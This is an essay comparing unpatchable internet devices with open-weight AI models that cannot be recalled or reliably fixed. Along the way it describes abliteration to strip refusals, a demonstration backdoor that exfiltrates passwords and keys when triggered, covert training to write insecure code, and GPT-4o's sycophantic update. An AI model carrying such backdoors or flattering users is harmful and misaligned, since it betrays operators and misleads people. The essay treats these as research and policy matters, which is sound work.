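# Schneier's Unpatchable Devices and AI Models That Cannot Be Recalled

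## What did Schneier argue in 2014, and what happened to the devices?

In January 2014 Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, argued in the magazine Wired that embedded devices were full of flaws that often nobody could patch. Embedded devices are products with computers inside them, such as routers, cameras, thermostats and cars, and the ones that connect to the internet make up the Internet of Things. A patch is a change to software already in use that removes a flaw, like the updates that phones and laptops install overnight. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download and then can neither take the copies back nor make their holders install a fix. How much the devices can teach us about AI models depends on what exactly went wrong with the devices and how much of it really could not be fixed.

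### The argument of the essay

Schneier (2014), in *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure—And Often Unpatchable*, began by comparing internet-connected devices to personal computers in the mid-1990s. Software companies had kept flaws secret and been slow to release fixes, which users seldom installed. He argued that security improved because researchers began publishing the flaws they found, which forced companies to release fixes faster, and because companies began installing updates automatically.

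The first change took some years. In *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, a chapter of his 2018 book, Schneier recalled that researchers in the early 1990s reported flaws only to the company, which usually did nothing. Researchers then began announcing publicly that a flaw existed, but companies called the attack theoretical or threatened to sue. Companies acted only when researchers published the details. This led to today's routine, in which a researcher reports the flaw to the company before publishing it, the company writes a patch, and users install it. The routine now runs on a large scale. Microsoft's monthly update for September 2026 fixed roughly 972 flaws, a record, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026).

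Schneier did not expect the routine to carry over to devices, because of how companies build them. Chip makers such as Broadcom and Qualcomm sell cheap router chips at a thin margin. The chip maker loads a version of Linux and other components onto the chip, does as little engineering as it can, and has little reason to revisit the package. A device maker, whose name often appears nowhere on the product, then picks a chip by price and features and builds the router around it. The company whose brand is on the box may add a user interface and check that everything works. By the time somebody finds a flaw, the chip maker is shipping its next chip and the device maker is fitting its product to that one. Schneier wrote that "no one has that job" of keeping the old software patched.

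The software is old even when the device is new. Schneier cited a survey of common home routers whose components were four to five years older than the router. The Linux version was at least four years old, and the file-sharing program Samba was at least six. Age matters because attackers keep studying code after its makers stop. In *(In)Security in Home Embedded Devices*, a talk at Harvard that June, the engineer Gettys (2014) pointed to research showing that unmaintained systems become more vulnerable with time.

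Chip makers also supplied many of their drivers, the small programs through which an operating system controls the hardware, without the source code that programmers write and can read. They provided only the machine instructions compiled from it, in files that engineers call binary blobs. Anyone can run a binary blob, but outsiders lack the source code they need to understand and rebuild it. Schneier thought this was the worst part of the problem and wrote that nobody could possibly patch such code. That was too strong, and in his 2018 chapter he made the weaker claim that missing source code makes patches much harder to write.

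Even a finished patch seldom reached the device. Owners had to find, download and install it by hand, and nobody told them about it. Internet providers could sometimes update routers remotely, but rarely did. Schneier thought publishing flaws would not help much either, because there were more devices than there had been computers, malicious software spread faster, and both makers and owners knew less. His later chapter adds a reason that is probably more fundamental. Computer and phone companies earn enough from their software to pay permanent security teams, and they compete partly on security, whereas the team that designs a video recorder breaks up when the recorder ships. Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a company that has people to fix it, but otherwise mainly informs attackers.

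### Three failures under one word

Schneier's essay uses "unpatchable" for three different situations without distinguishing them. Sometimes nobody can make a fix that the device will accept, because its code is a binary blob or it has no way to install new software. Sometimes a competent engineer could write the fix, but no company employs anyone to do it. And sometimes the fix exists but owners don't install it. Strictly speaking, only devices in the first situation are unpatchable, though the word "often" in the title allows for the others. The distinction matters in practice because each problem needs a different solution. Automatic updates don't help when nobody is paid to repair the flaw, and an owner who never hears of a patch gets no benefit from the code being open source.

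Most of Schneier's own evidence concerns problems that could have been repaired. He reported that a researcher had tested thirty home routers and broken into half of them. His later chapter dates that test to 2010, so it was more than three years old when he cited it. The test showed that the routers had flaws but not whether anyone could have fixed them, and the survey of old components is evidence of neglect.

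Schneier's largest count of devices actually broken into was 4.5 million routers in Brazil. This case is the most instructive because Securelist's *The tale of one thousand and one DSL modems* describes the whole episode. From 2011 criminals scanned the internet for modems with a flaw that revealed the administrator's password. A script logged in, changed the password to lock the owner out, and redirected the modem to servers that sent people to fake bank pages. The flaw seemed to lie in a driver for Broadcom chips, and six manufacturers had built it into their products. This is the kind of component Schneier had in mind when he wrote about blobs. Some of the manufacturers did issue corrected software, after banks, internet providers and government agencies had met about the problem and customers had begun to complain. By March 2012 Brazil's computer emergency team counted 300,000 modems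 still compromised, about one in fifteen. Banks had also exposed the criminals' servers, so the drop was not due to the new software alone. But engineers were able to fix the flaw, and for a year hardly anyone had taken responsibility for doing so.

A clearer example of unpatchable devices came in 2017, when the Amnesia botnet, a collection of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely, took over digital video recorders. The flaw it exploited had, as Schneier noted, been public and fixed for a year, but none of the recorders already sold could take the fix.

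The remedies in the 2014 essay match the failures fairly well. Schneier wanted open-source drivers, so that internet providers and other companies could maintain a device for as long as anyone used it, and automatic updates, so that fixes would reach the devices. He also wanted manufacturers to be pressured into designing better products, and he expected the large internet providers to apply that pressure. They take the calls when a router crashes and often have to send out a new one, which can cost them a year's profit from that customer. The evidence from Brazil is mixed. Complaints to providers helped get the updates released, but Securelist also blamed the providers for handing out older, cheaper modems with vulnerable software.

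### Mirai, and a harder conclusion

In October 2016 an attacker knocked Twitter, Reddit, PayPal and dozens of other sites offline for most of a day. The attacker used Mirai, a botnet of webcams, video recorders and routers, many of which still had their default passwords. The botnet flooded Dyn, a company that directed traffic to those sites, with more data than it could handle, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

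A month later Schneier (2016), in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, told Congress that the exploited cameras and recorders could not be patched and would stay online for years, if not decades. He said people keep a video recorder for ten years and a refrigerator for twenty-five, and expect to replace a thermostat "approximately never". In 2014 he had looked to internet providers' commercial interest for a solution, but now he argued that the market offered none. The owner of a hijacked webcam does not notice, because the webcam still works, and the seller is now selling newer models. The attack harms Dyn and everyone trying to reach Dyn's customers, none of whom took part in the sale. He called this harm "a form of invisible pollution" and asked for minimum security standards or legal liability for manufacturers.

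This is a better argument than the one in the essay, and it would hold even if the technology improved. If engineers opened the source code of every driver and built an update channel into every camera, neither buyers nor sellers would gain much by paying for patches.

Some of Schneier's colleagues had tired of such warnings. In *IoT Security’s Train Analogy*, the security specialist Daniel Miessler (2017) compared connected devices to a train for billions of passengers, hastily built from spare parts, with the free market as its conductor and security professionals waving their arms on the platform. He later criticised Schneier by name for his writing about devices in general, and Schneier (2018) reprinted the passage in *Daniel Miessler on My Writings about IoT Security*. Miessler wrote that everyone paying attention already knew that things would go badly, and that they would happen anyway: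 "Obvious. Not interesting. Not novel." A reader's comment under the post quotes him comparing connected devices to household electricity, which burned down houses and killed people but was still worth having.

Schneier conceded most of Miessler's argument. He agreed that shouting down the whole enterprise does not reduce the risks, said he did not want to stop the Internet of Things, and promised to reread his book manuscript for places where he sounded like a prophet of doom. But he still thought the risks were considerable and would grow. Miessler did not really disagree on the facts, since he too expected "a carnival of horrors". The electricity comparison leaves out the point of the 2016 testimony. A family with bad wiring had a strong reason to call an electrician because it could lose its own house, but the owner of a hijacked camera has no such reason to get it fixed.

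### How the forecast fared

Many insecure devices are still in use. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities moved against four botnets that had together hijacked more than three million machines, mostly devices such as video recorders, web cameras and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some of the botnets' attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. The operators rented access to other criminals, much as Schneier had predicted in 2014 when he wrote that easy tools would bring in unskilled attackers. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, Krebs on Security (2026), that one of the two prime suspects behind the botnet KimWolf was fifteen years old.

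Seizing a botnet's control servers does not repair the devices it infected, and Krebs on Security described newer botnets copying KimWolf's methods and competing for the same pool of vulnerable devices. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from floods of traffic, counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and said the police action was a possible cause. The seizures came before the second quarter began, so the timing fits that explanation only loosely. Attacks of all sizes on Cloudflare's network roughly tripled over the year to that third quarter, to 18.2 million.

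The age of the flaws matters more than the size of the botnets. Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (August 2026) reported on a new botnet built on Mirai's framework. The security firm Fortinet had observed it in operation, and its analysis, republished in Japanese as ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), lists the flaws the attackers tried. The oldest entered the public catalogue in 2007, and another, in several Netgear routers, in 2016. Fortinet recorded attempts, not successes, but attackers would have little reason to keep using a ten-year-old method if it never worked.

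Many of these devices go unpatched because their makers have ended support. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* lists routers from Netgear, TP-Link, D-Link and Zyxel that still handle modern networking but have publicly known flaws their makers will never officially patch. Regulation can also cut off updates by accident. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026) reported that American restrictions on foreign-made routers would have stopped updates to units already in use if the FCC had not extended a waiver, which now runs until 2029.

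However, the botnet counts overstate the failure of patching. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, described 1.3 million television boxes that, according to Google, their Chinese manufacturer shipped with malicious software already installed. No patch from the manufacturer would have helped, because it was the source of the malware. KimWolf also spread largely through television boxes, by exploiting a weakness in services that rent out household internet addresses. When a small security firm, Synthient, exposed the weakness, dozens of those services patched their own networks. This helped break the botnet into smaller pieces, though the boxes were no safer than before. Schneier had foreseen something like this in an undated interview, Schneier on Security's *Schneier on “Really Bad” IoT Security*. He said the problem would get solved "by weird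 stuff", such as security inside the network, to make up for the poor quality of the devices.

Expensive products have become easier to patch. In 2015 Chrysler had to fix a security flaw in 1.4 million vehicles, and its only option was to mail every owner a USB drive to plug into the dashboard. Tesla was already updating its cars overnight. Schneier judged in 2018 that the difficulty was probably temporary for costly devices, and the car industry has largely proved him right. AutoSoftToday's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026), an unofficial tracker of American safety data, dates the first widely recognised remote recall to 2014, when Tesla carried one out. (American car regulators use "recall" for any such safety repair, including remote ones.) AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) counted 39 software recalls covering 7.05 million vehicles in the first three months of 2026.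 Manufacturers could carry out 15 of them remotely, and those covered 5.78 million vehicles, or 82 per cent. Most of the recalls still needed a visit to a dealer, so the change is incomplete.

Schneier's forecast was therefore right about cheap devices but too gloomy about expensive ones, whose manufacturers overcame the technical obstacles once they had money and a reputation at stake. So far the harm has been more a steady run of outages, extortion and financial losses than the disaster he expected. Some victims of the four botnets lost tens of thousands of dollars. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay written with Barath Raghavan about an AI model that finds software flaws by itself, he still divided systems into patchable and unpatchable. Phones, browsers and major internet services were in the first group. Household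 appliances and industrial equipment were in the second, and he and Raghavan advised putting those behind a strict and constantly updated firewall.

### From devices to models

That essay treats AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software, but an AI model can also have flaws of its own. The kind of model behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets through training and which determine how the model responds. What happens to a flaw after release depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet without receiving the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them.

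The 2014 essay does not mention AI, but AI models can be compared to the devices. A hosted model is like the Tesla, because the provider changes it in one place and users get the changed version whether or not they asked for it. An open-weight model is like the video recorder, because each copy stays as it was when downloaded unless its holder changes it. The developer can publish a corrected version, just as there was a corrected version of the software that Amnesia exploited, but it cannot install that version on anyone else's machine or remove the old one.

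## Why can a released AI model not be recalled or reliably fixed?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That count probably overstates the number of users, since one company may download the same file many times. If the same flaw had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not have switched the downloaded copies back, and it has no list of the people using them.

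What a developer can do about a flaw in an open-weight model depends on whether anyone can make a fix, whether the fix can reach the copies people hold, whether those people will install it, and whether the developer can withdraw the model if all that fails.

### Can anyone make a fix?

An engineer who finds a flaw in a router's login page can usually trace it to particular lines of code, and most software patches change only a few lines. A model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, which are numbers. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023, has some seventy billion of them in a file of about 129 gigabytes, and nobody can point to the ones that make it answer a dangerous question. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares open models with open-source software and finds no clear link between a model's weights and its behaviour like the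 one between source code and what a program does. Publishing the training data and training code doesn't solve this, because there is too much data to inspect. Engineers can still patch the scripts that load and run a model, because those are ordinary code.

Developers therefore try to repair a model by training it further. In fine-tuning, they give the finished model examples of the behaviour they want, such as refusals of dangerous requests, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that behaviour more likely. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. One common method increases the model's errors on the material to be forgotten, the reverse of ordinary training, while keeping errors low on a sample of what the model should retain. Both techniques take much less computation than building a model, but afterwards the model may still have an ability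 it no longer shows.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, under more favourable conditions than a developer normally has. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens (fragments of words) of English and a billion of Korean. To remove the Korean, they trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two gave practically the same ones. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had completely forgotten its Korean.

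The researchers next trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered Korean quickly, while the English-only model learned it much more slowly. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the English-only model, was about as slow as that model. All three had behaved alike beforehand, so the difference must have come from something left in the bilingual model's weights. The same thing happened with arithmetic, when the researchers removed a model's multiplication and division but kept its addition and subtraction.

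This kind of training can restore a forbidden ability by accident as well as on purpose. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, worked with a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it forget ten of the authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Training on questions about the full names of other authors brought back the forgotten names more reliably than training on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces and jobs. The form of the sentences mattered more than their subject. The researchers could largely prevent the recovery by rephrasing the material in many ways before the unlearning, so this weakness may be curable. But companies often download open-weight models to fine-tune them, and they could undo a repair without knowing it had been made.

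Unwanted abilities can be removed more durably, but this takes a lot of computation and can weaken the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues took a model that had undergone unlearning, mixed random noise into its weights, which damaged all its abilities, and then trained it to reproduce the outputs it had given before the damage. The more noise they added, the longer this training took and the harder it became to bring the unwanted ability back. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one never trained on the unwanted material. This took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. They also used the method to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. That knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues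 attributed the drop to using only a small fraction of the original amount of training data.

Retraining from scratch without the harmful material is the most expensive fix, but Zingg and colleagues consider it the only way to be certain that a flaw is gone. They doubt that developers will do it each time somebody finds one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the computing needed to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, when anyone could rent the machines to run it for about $4 an hour. The cost of training leading models was already rising. Even a retrained model may have other flaws, because it composes new text every time and can produce something harmful that it did not learn from any single document.

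A partial fix can still be useful. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) left the model's weights unchanged and trained a short string of numbers, equivalent to about fifty tokens, which the user's software places before every request. For a version of Llama 2, this added 0.003 per cent to the number of weights. The patched models produced much less toxic and gender-biased text, almost matching versions made safer by other methods. The patch suppresses bad behaviour without removing the underlying ability, and anyone can leave it off. It can therefore work for a company that wants its chatbot to be polite, but not for a developer worried about the person running the model.

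### Can the fix reach the copies?

Zingg and colleagues point out that models have no established counterpart to app stores and automatic updaters. People can run open weights on machines with no internet connection and may never hear that a new version exists. Arif and colleagues imagine a vendor sending its patch to customers, who apply it themselves. This could work where the vendor knows who its customers are, but the vendor doesn't know who downloaded a free file two years ago.

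Many of the copies in use are also derivatives, which other people have made by altering or further training the original weights, and a patch made for the original may not work on them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face, then tried to make one patch that would work on all models with the same base. Han and Takahashi extracted the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. They packaged it as a small add-on that strengthens this pattern in any model with the same base, and scored the results from 0 to 100 on resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with hacking, answering harmless requests, and general ability.

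The patch raised the average score across eight public models in the family from 36.1 to 38.4, recovering about half of what they had lost relative to Meta's version. But three of the eight got worse by between one and two points. These figures are rough, since three AI judges marked the answers and agreed unanimously on only 22 per cent of them. Rebuilding the patch with a different set of harmless prompts turned one of the three losses into a small gain. A single patch can therefore help many derivatives, but somebody has to test it on each one, and no developer is likely to test thousands of models that strangers have made.

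Han and Takahashi recommend releasing safety patches like theirs in stages and after a review, because anyone who applies their add-on with its sign reversed may weaken a model's refusals instead of strengthening them. This precaution probably protects little, because people already know how to remove refusals from open weights. The usual technique, called abliteration, finds the direction in the weights that corresponds to refusing and subtracts it.

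Abliterated copies also show how altered models spread. In October 2026 Schneier on Security (2026) quoted a team that had found them on Hugging Face for most of the popular open-weight models, including gpt-oss, and warned that people download them without checking what else has changed. To show the danger, the team built a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. They needed only an open model, a public dataset and a rented processor. The team ran a version with seven billion weights inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model answered ordinary requests normally, but when the trigger appeared it sent the project's passwords and keys to an outsider.

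The model the team distributed contained only a web address from which to fetch the harmful instructions, so whoever controlled the address could change the model's behaviour months later without retraining it. An attacker can therefore build an update channel into an altered copy, which the original developer never had. Schneier commented that AI systems are open to every supply-chain attack that threatens ordinary software.

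### Will the people who hold copies install it?

A company that discovers such a backdoor in its model has a strong reason to remove it, because the backdoor harms the operator, meaning whoever runs the model. But the operator may lose nothing by leaving in place a flaw that lets people misuse the model, for example to write malicious software. Seger and colleagues made this point in 2023, when open models were much weaker. An ordinary software patch usually benefits the people who install it, by improving the program or protecting them from attacks, but a safety patch for a model often removes something the model could do. Their example was an image generator that could make nude art. Users who wanted that function had a reason to keep the old version, and even to keep quiet about other flaws so that nobody would press them to update.

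Safety patches can also make a model less useful to people who want nothing improper. Han and Takahashi tested an earlier patch, SafetyLock, on the same eight Llama models. It raised the score for resisting harmful requests by 5.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones from 30.0 to 16.2, and general ability fell from 7.3 to 1.1. A business whose model turned away ordinary customers at that rate would justifiably uninstall the patch. Han and Takahashi's own patch did much less damage, so the harm depends on the design, but users have to test a patch to find out how much it does.

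Many people prefer models with fewer restrictions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". This is a count of published models, so it is weak evidence of how many people use or for what purpose, and some of the demand must come from researchers and from users tired of needless refusals. But people who sought out a model without safeguards will not install a patch that restores them.

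Ordinary software companies can press users to update by showing warnings they cannot ignore, or by making the program refuse to run until they do. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because the user chooses the program that runs the weights and can strip out any filter or check that came with them. Neglect adds to the problem, as it did with routers, because patches often go unapplied even when nobody has a motive to refuse them. Seger and colleagues noted that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to apply its patches, even where the licence requires it, sometimes because the new version breaks something else.

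### Can the developer withdraw the model?

A developer can delete a model's weights from its own site and ask others to do the same. This ends at least the official distribution, but a recall would also have to retrieve or disable the copies that people already have. Hugging Face recently took down a model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, which stopped new downloads from that page but did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Stokel-Walker found plenty of similar models still on the site. Each faulty car returned in a recall leaves one fewer on the road, but a single surviving copy of a model's weights is enough for someone to start distributing it again.

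The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, comes to the same conclusion. Developers cannot fully roll back an open-weight release, because copies survive where people have stored or reposted them, and nothing guarantees that users will adopt a corrected version. Casper and colleagues accept that ending distribution can still make a model much less accessible, and a casual user who finds the page gone may not search further. It does least to stop a determined user, who can keep a copy in case the page disappears.

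The same permanence is one of the attractions of open weights, because a recall would cut off people who depend on a model for legitimate work. Zingg and colleagues count it as a benefit that nobody can take a published model away from a user who has the hardware to run it. They add that a country relying on old weights will keep its access but fall behind the frontier as newer models come out.

### Models that someone can switch off

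Providers can withdraw the models they host. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to abruptly disable both models for all its customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

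Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a separate program that screens for attempts to exploit the model, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Every customer had gone nearly three weeks without the models because of a flaw that was slight by Anthropic's account. Zingg and colleagues cite the episode as an example of the risk a country takes when it depends on models it does not control.

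A classifier of this kind runs outside the model and does not change its weights. OpenAI likewise dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an earlier version rather than repairing the new one. Providers of hosted models are not much better than anyone else at repairing weights, but they control the only copies in use, so they can replace a flawed model or add filters that users cannot remove.

If a manufacturer installs a model as part of the software on a phone, car or other device, it can replace the model through its usual software updates, and most owners will never notice. This works only while the device goes online and the manufacturer still supports it. After support ends, the model stays as it is, like the software in an old router.

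## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Suppose a developer manages to write a working patch for its open-weight model, and people hold a million copies of the model. In his 2018 chapter, Schneier gave the industry's rule of thumb for how quickly people install patches: a quarter on the day of issue, a quarter within the month, a quarter within the year, and a quarter never. By that rule, 750,000 copies would still have the flaw after the first day, 500,000 after a month, and 250,000 from the end of the first year onward.

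### Who is harmed

Whether that is a good result depends on the flaw. If the flaw harms the operator, as a backdoor that leaks passwords does, the patch has protected three-quarters of the people at risk. If the flaw enables misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon, the patch has achieved very little, because most of the people who installed it would never have asked for such help. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one unpatched copy. Even if 99.999 per cent of holders had installed the patch, ten unpatched copies would remain, and anyone could duplicate them.

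Zingg and colleagues count this among the basic differences between models and ordinary software. Each person who patches an ordinary program leaves attackers with less to attack, but when harmless users update a model, somebody else can still hurt people with an old copy. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, made a similar distinction in *Public Safety* (2024), judging that flaws the operator does not want are easier to prevent than harm the operator intends.

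Embedded devices fall somewhere between laptops and open-weight models. The flaw in the Brazilian modems harmed their owners, but the cameras in the Mirai botnet harmed Dyn and its customers while the owners noticed nothing, so in that respect a camera is more like an open-weight model. But if owners had patched half of Mirai's cameras, the flood of traffic would have been roughly half as large. Schneier's comparison with pollution therefore suits the cameras, since cutting pollution by three-quarters is a real gain. It doesn't suit misuse of a model, because the number of old copies hardly matters until it reaches zero.

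The figure of 250,000 is probably too low for a model, because the rule of thumb comes from software with working update channels, which open-weight models lack. Schneier added that military, industrial and healthcare systems have lower patching rates, because their software is specialised and a patch is more likely to break something. Companies that have fine-tuned a model for their own work have the same reason to hesitate to update it.

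Some operators would have a motive to patch a flaw in their model but would not know it was there. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) describes a coding model that someone has secretly trained to write insecure code only for particular organisations. Rescorla points out that models make mistakes without any tampering, so a victim would find it hard to tell malice from an ordinary error.

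### What openness does

In 2014, closed code was a large part of the problem, and Schneier wanted open-source drivers so that other people could maintain a device after its makers lost interest. Applying the same remedy directly to AI models would make a recall impossible, because a developer who publishes a model gives up control of the copies.

"Open" means different things for drivers and for AI models. An open-source driver comes with its source code, so a stranger can change and rebuild it, but most open-weight models come without their training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that outsiders can tinker with such a model but cannot rebuild it, much as nobody can work out a cake's exact recipe from the finished cake. They also point out that open-source projects share the work of repair. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly send improvements to Linux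 so that it runs well on their chips, and every other user benefits. Outsiders cannot confidently do this for a model, because they cannot predict how their change will affect the rest of its behaviour. A company that finds a deep flaw in a model may have to ask the original developer to deal with it, as it would with a closed product.

Model weights are much like Schneier's binary blobs in that both come without the materials used to make them. But changing what a blob does takes a skilled engineer, whereas changing what a model does takes a set of examples and some rented computing. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without making it less capable. People who couldn't modify a blob can therefore modify a model easily, but they are much better at removing safeguards than at repairing faults.

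Publishing the missing materials would also help less with a model than with a driver. A few developers, including the American institute Ai2 and the Swiss project Apertus, release their training data and code along with the weights. A sceptic can rebuild a software program from its source and check that it matches the distributed file bit for bit. Zingg and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for models, because training twice on the same data gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to train a model even once.

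Binary blobs may be getting easier to read. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier predicted that AI tools would soon find flaws in commercial products without seeing the source code. If he is right, people may be able to repair abandoned drivers before they can repair abandoned models.

Schneier's case for openness carries over to operators who want their model to be safe. NTIA pointed out that outside researchers can examine open weights for faults, and that a company building a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health advice that a general developer would not think of. Openness helps with flaws that harm operators and their customers, but it does not stop an operator from removing the filters.

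### Who gains when somebody publishes a flaw

Schneier credited public disclosure with forcing software companies to repair their products. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which raised the question of whether disclosure would do the same for AI. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also drew their arguments from that field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that arguments from software security carry over to AI and set out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

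How much attackers gain from a published discovery depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the discovery but not to make it. How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on a solution once it is public, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

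Software does well on these tests. Attackers often find flaws on their own, and the company can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. A cheap router contains software, but it is more like the locks, because an engineer may be able to write the patch in an afternoon but somebody still has to get it onto the router in every house.

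For an open-weight model, the answer again depends on who is harmed. Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in a popular model. The attacker who planted it already knows about it, but the operators don't. Publication clearly favours the defenders, because even without a patch they can switch to another model, which costs far less than changing the locks. Publishing a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards does less good and less harm. People who hold the weights can already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so the trick gives them little, and a patch would not reach the ones who mean harm.

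Zingg and colleagues note that attacks developed on open weights sometimes succeed against unrelated models. NTIA gives the example of a method found on Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Providers of hosted models can act on a warning, so it makes sense to tell them before telling the public.

Shevlane and Dafoe focused mainly on the publication of AI research and on harms that no software change can prevent. In their example, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices. That trust is useful in ordinary life and very hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication helps security less in AI than in software.

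Software's advantage has shrunk since then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could work backwards from published fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser to build attacks before users received the update. It succeeded with all six releases they tried, though similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a router's owner never installs the update, attackers can exploit the flaw indefinitely, so publishing a fix is now riskier for devices than it was in 2014.

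### How they age

Devices are dangerous partly because people keep them for so long. Schneier's example in 2018 was a car that one owner drives for a decade and sells to another, who drives it for another decade before someone exports it for further use. A manufacturer that supported its cars for only twenty years would have to be able to update twenty to thirty versions of its software. Computers can also stay in use for a long time, and about 140 million were still running Windows XP when Schneier wrote, though Microsoft had ended support for it in 2014.

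AI models go out of date much faster. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

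Other measurements give similar gaps. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Lee and Barry (2026) found a longer lag in hacking skill in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimates differ because they use different tests and models. If the pattern lasts, an ability that a company now keeps behind filters on its own computers will probably be available within a year in a file that nobody can withdraw.

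A superseded model will be just as capable in ten years as it is today, and more people will be able to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

The danger from an old model file depends more on its targets than on how the model compares with newer ones. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older one could exploit, so the old model should gradually become less dangerous to a well-maintained browser, but it would remain dangerous to devices that nobody patches. Biology may be worse, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out. A model that could help someone make such a virus would not become safer when a more capable model appeared. Open-weight models might also come to run on insecure devices themselves, a possibility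 that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues take seriously in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

### Does one more open model matter?

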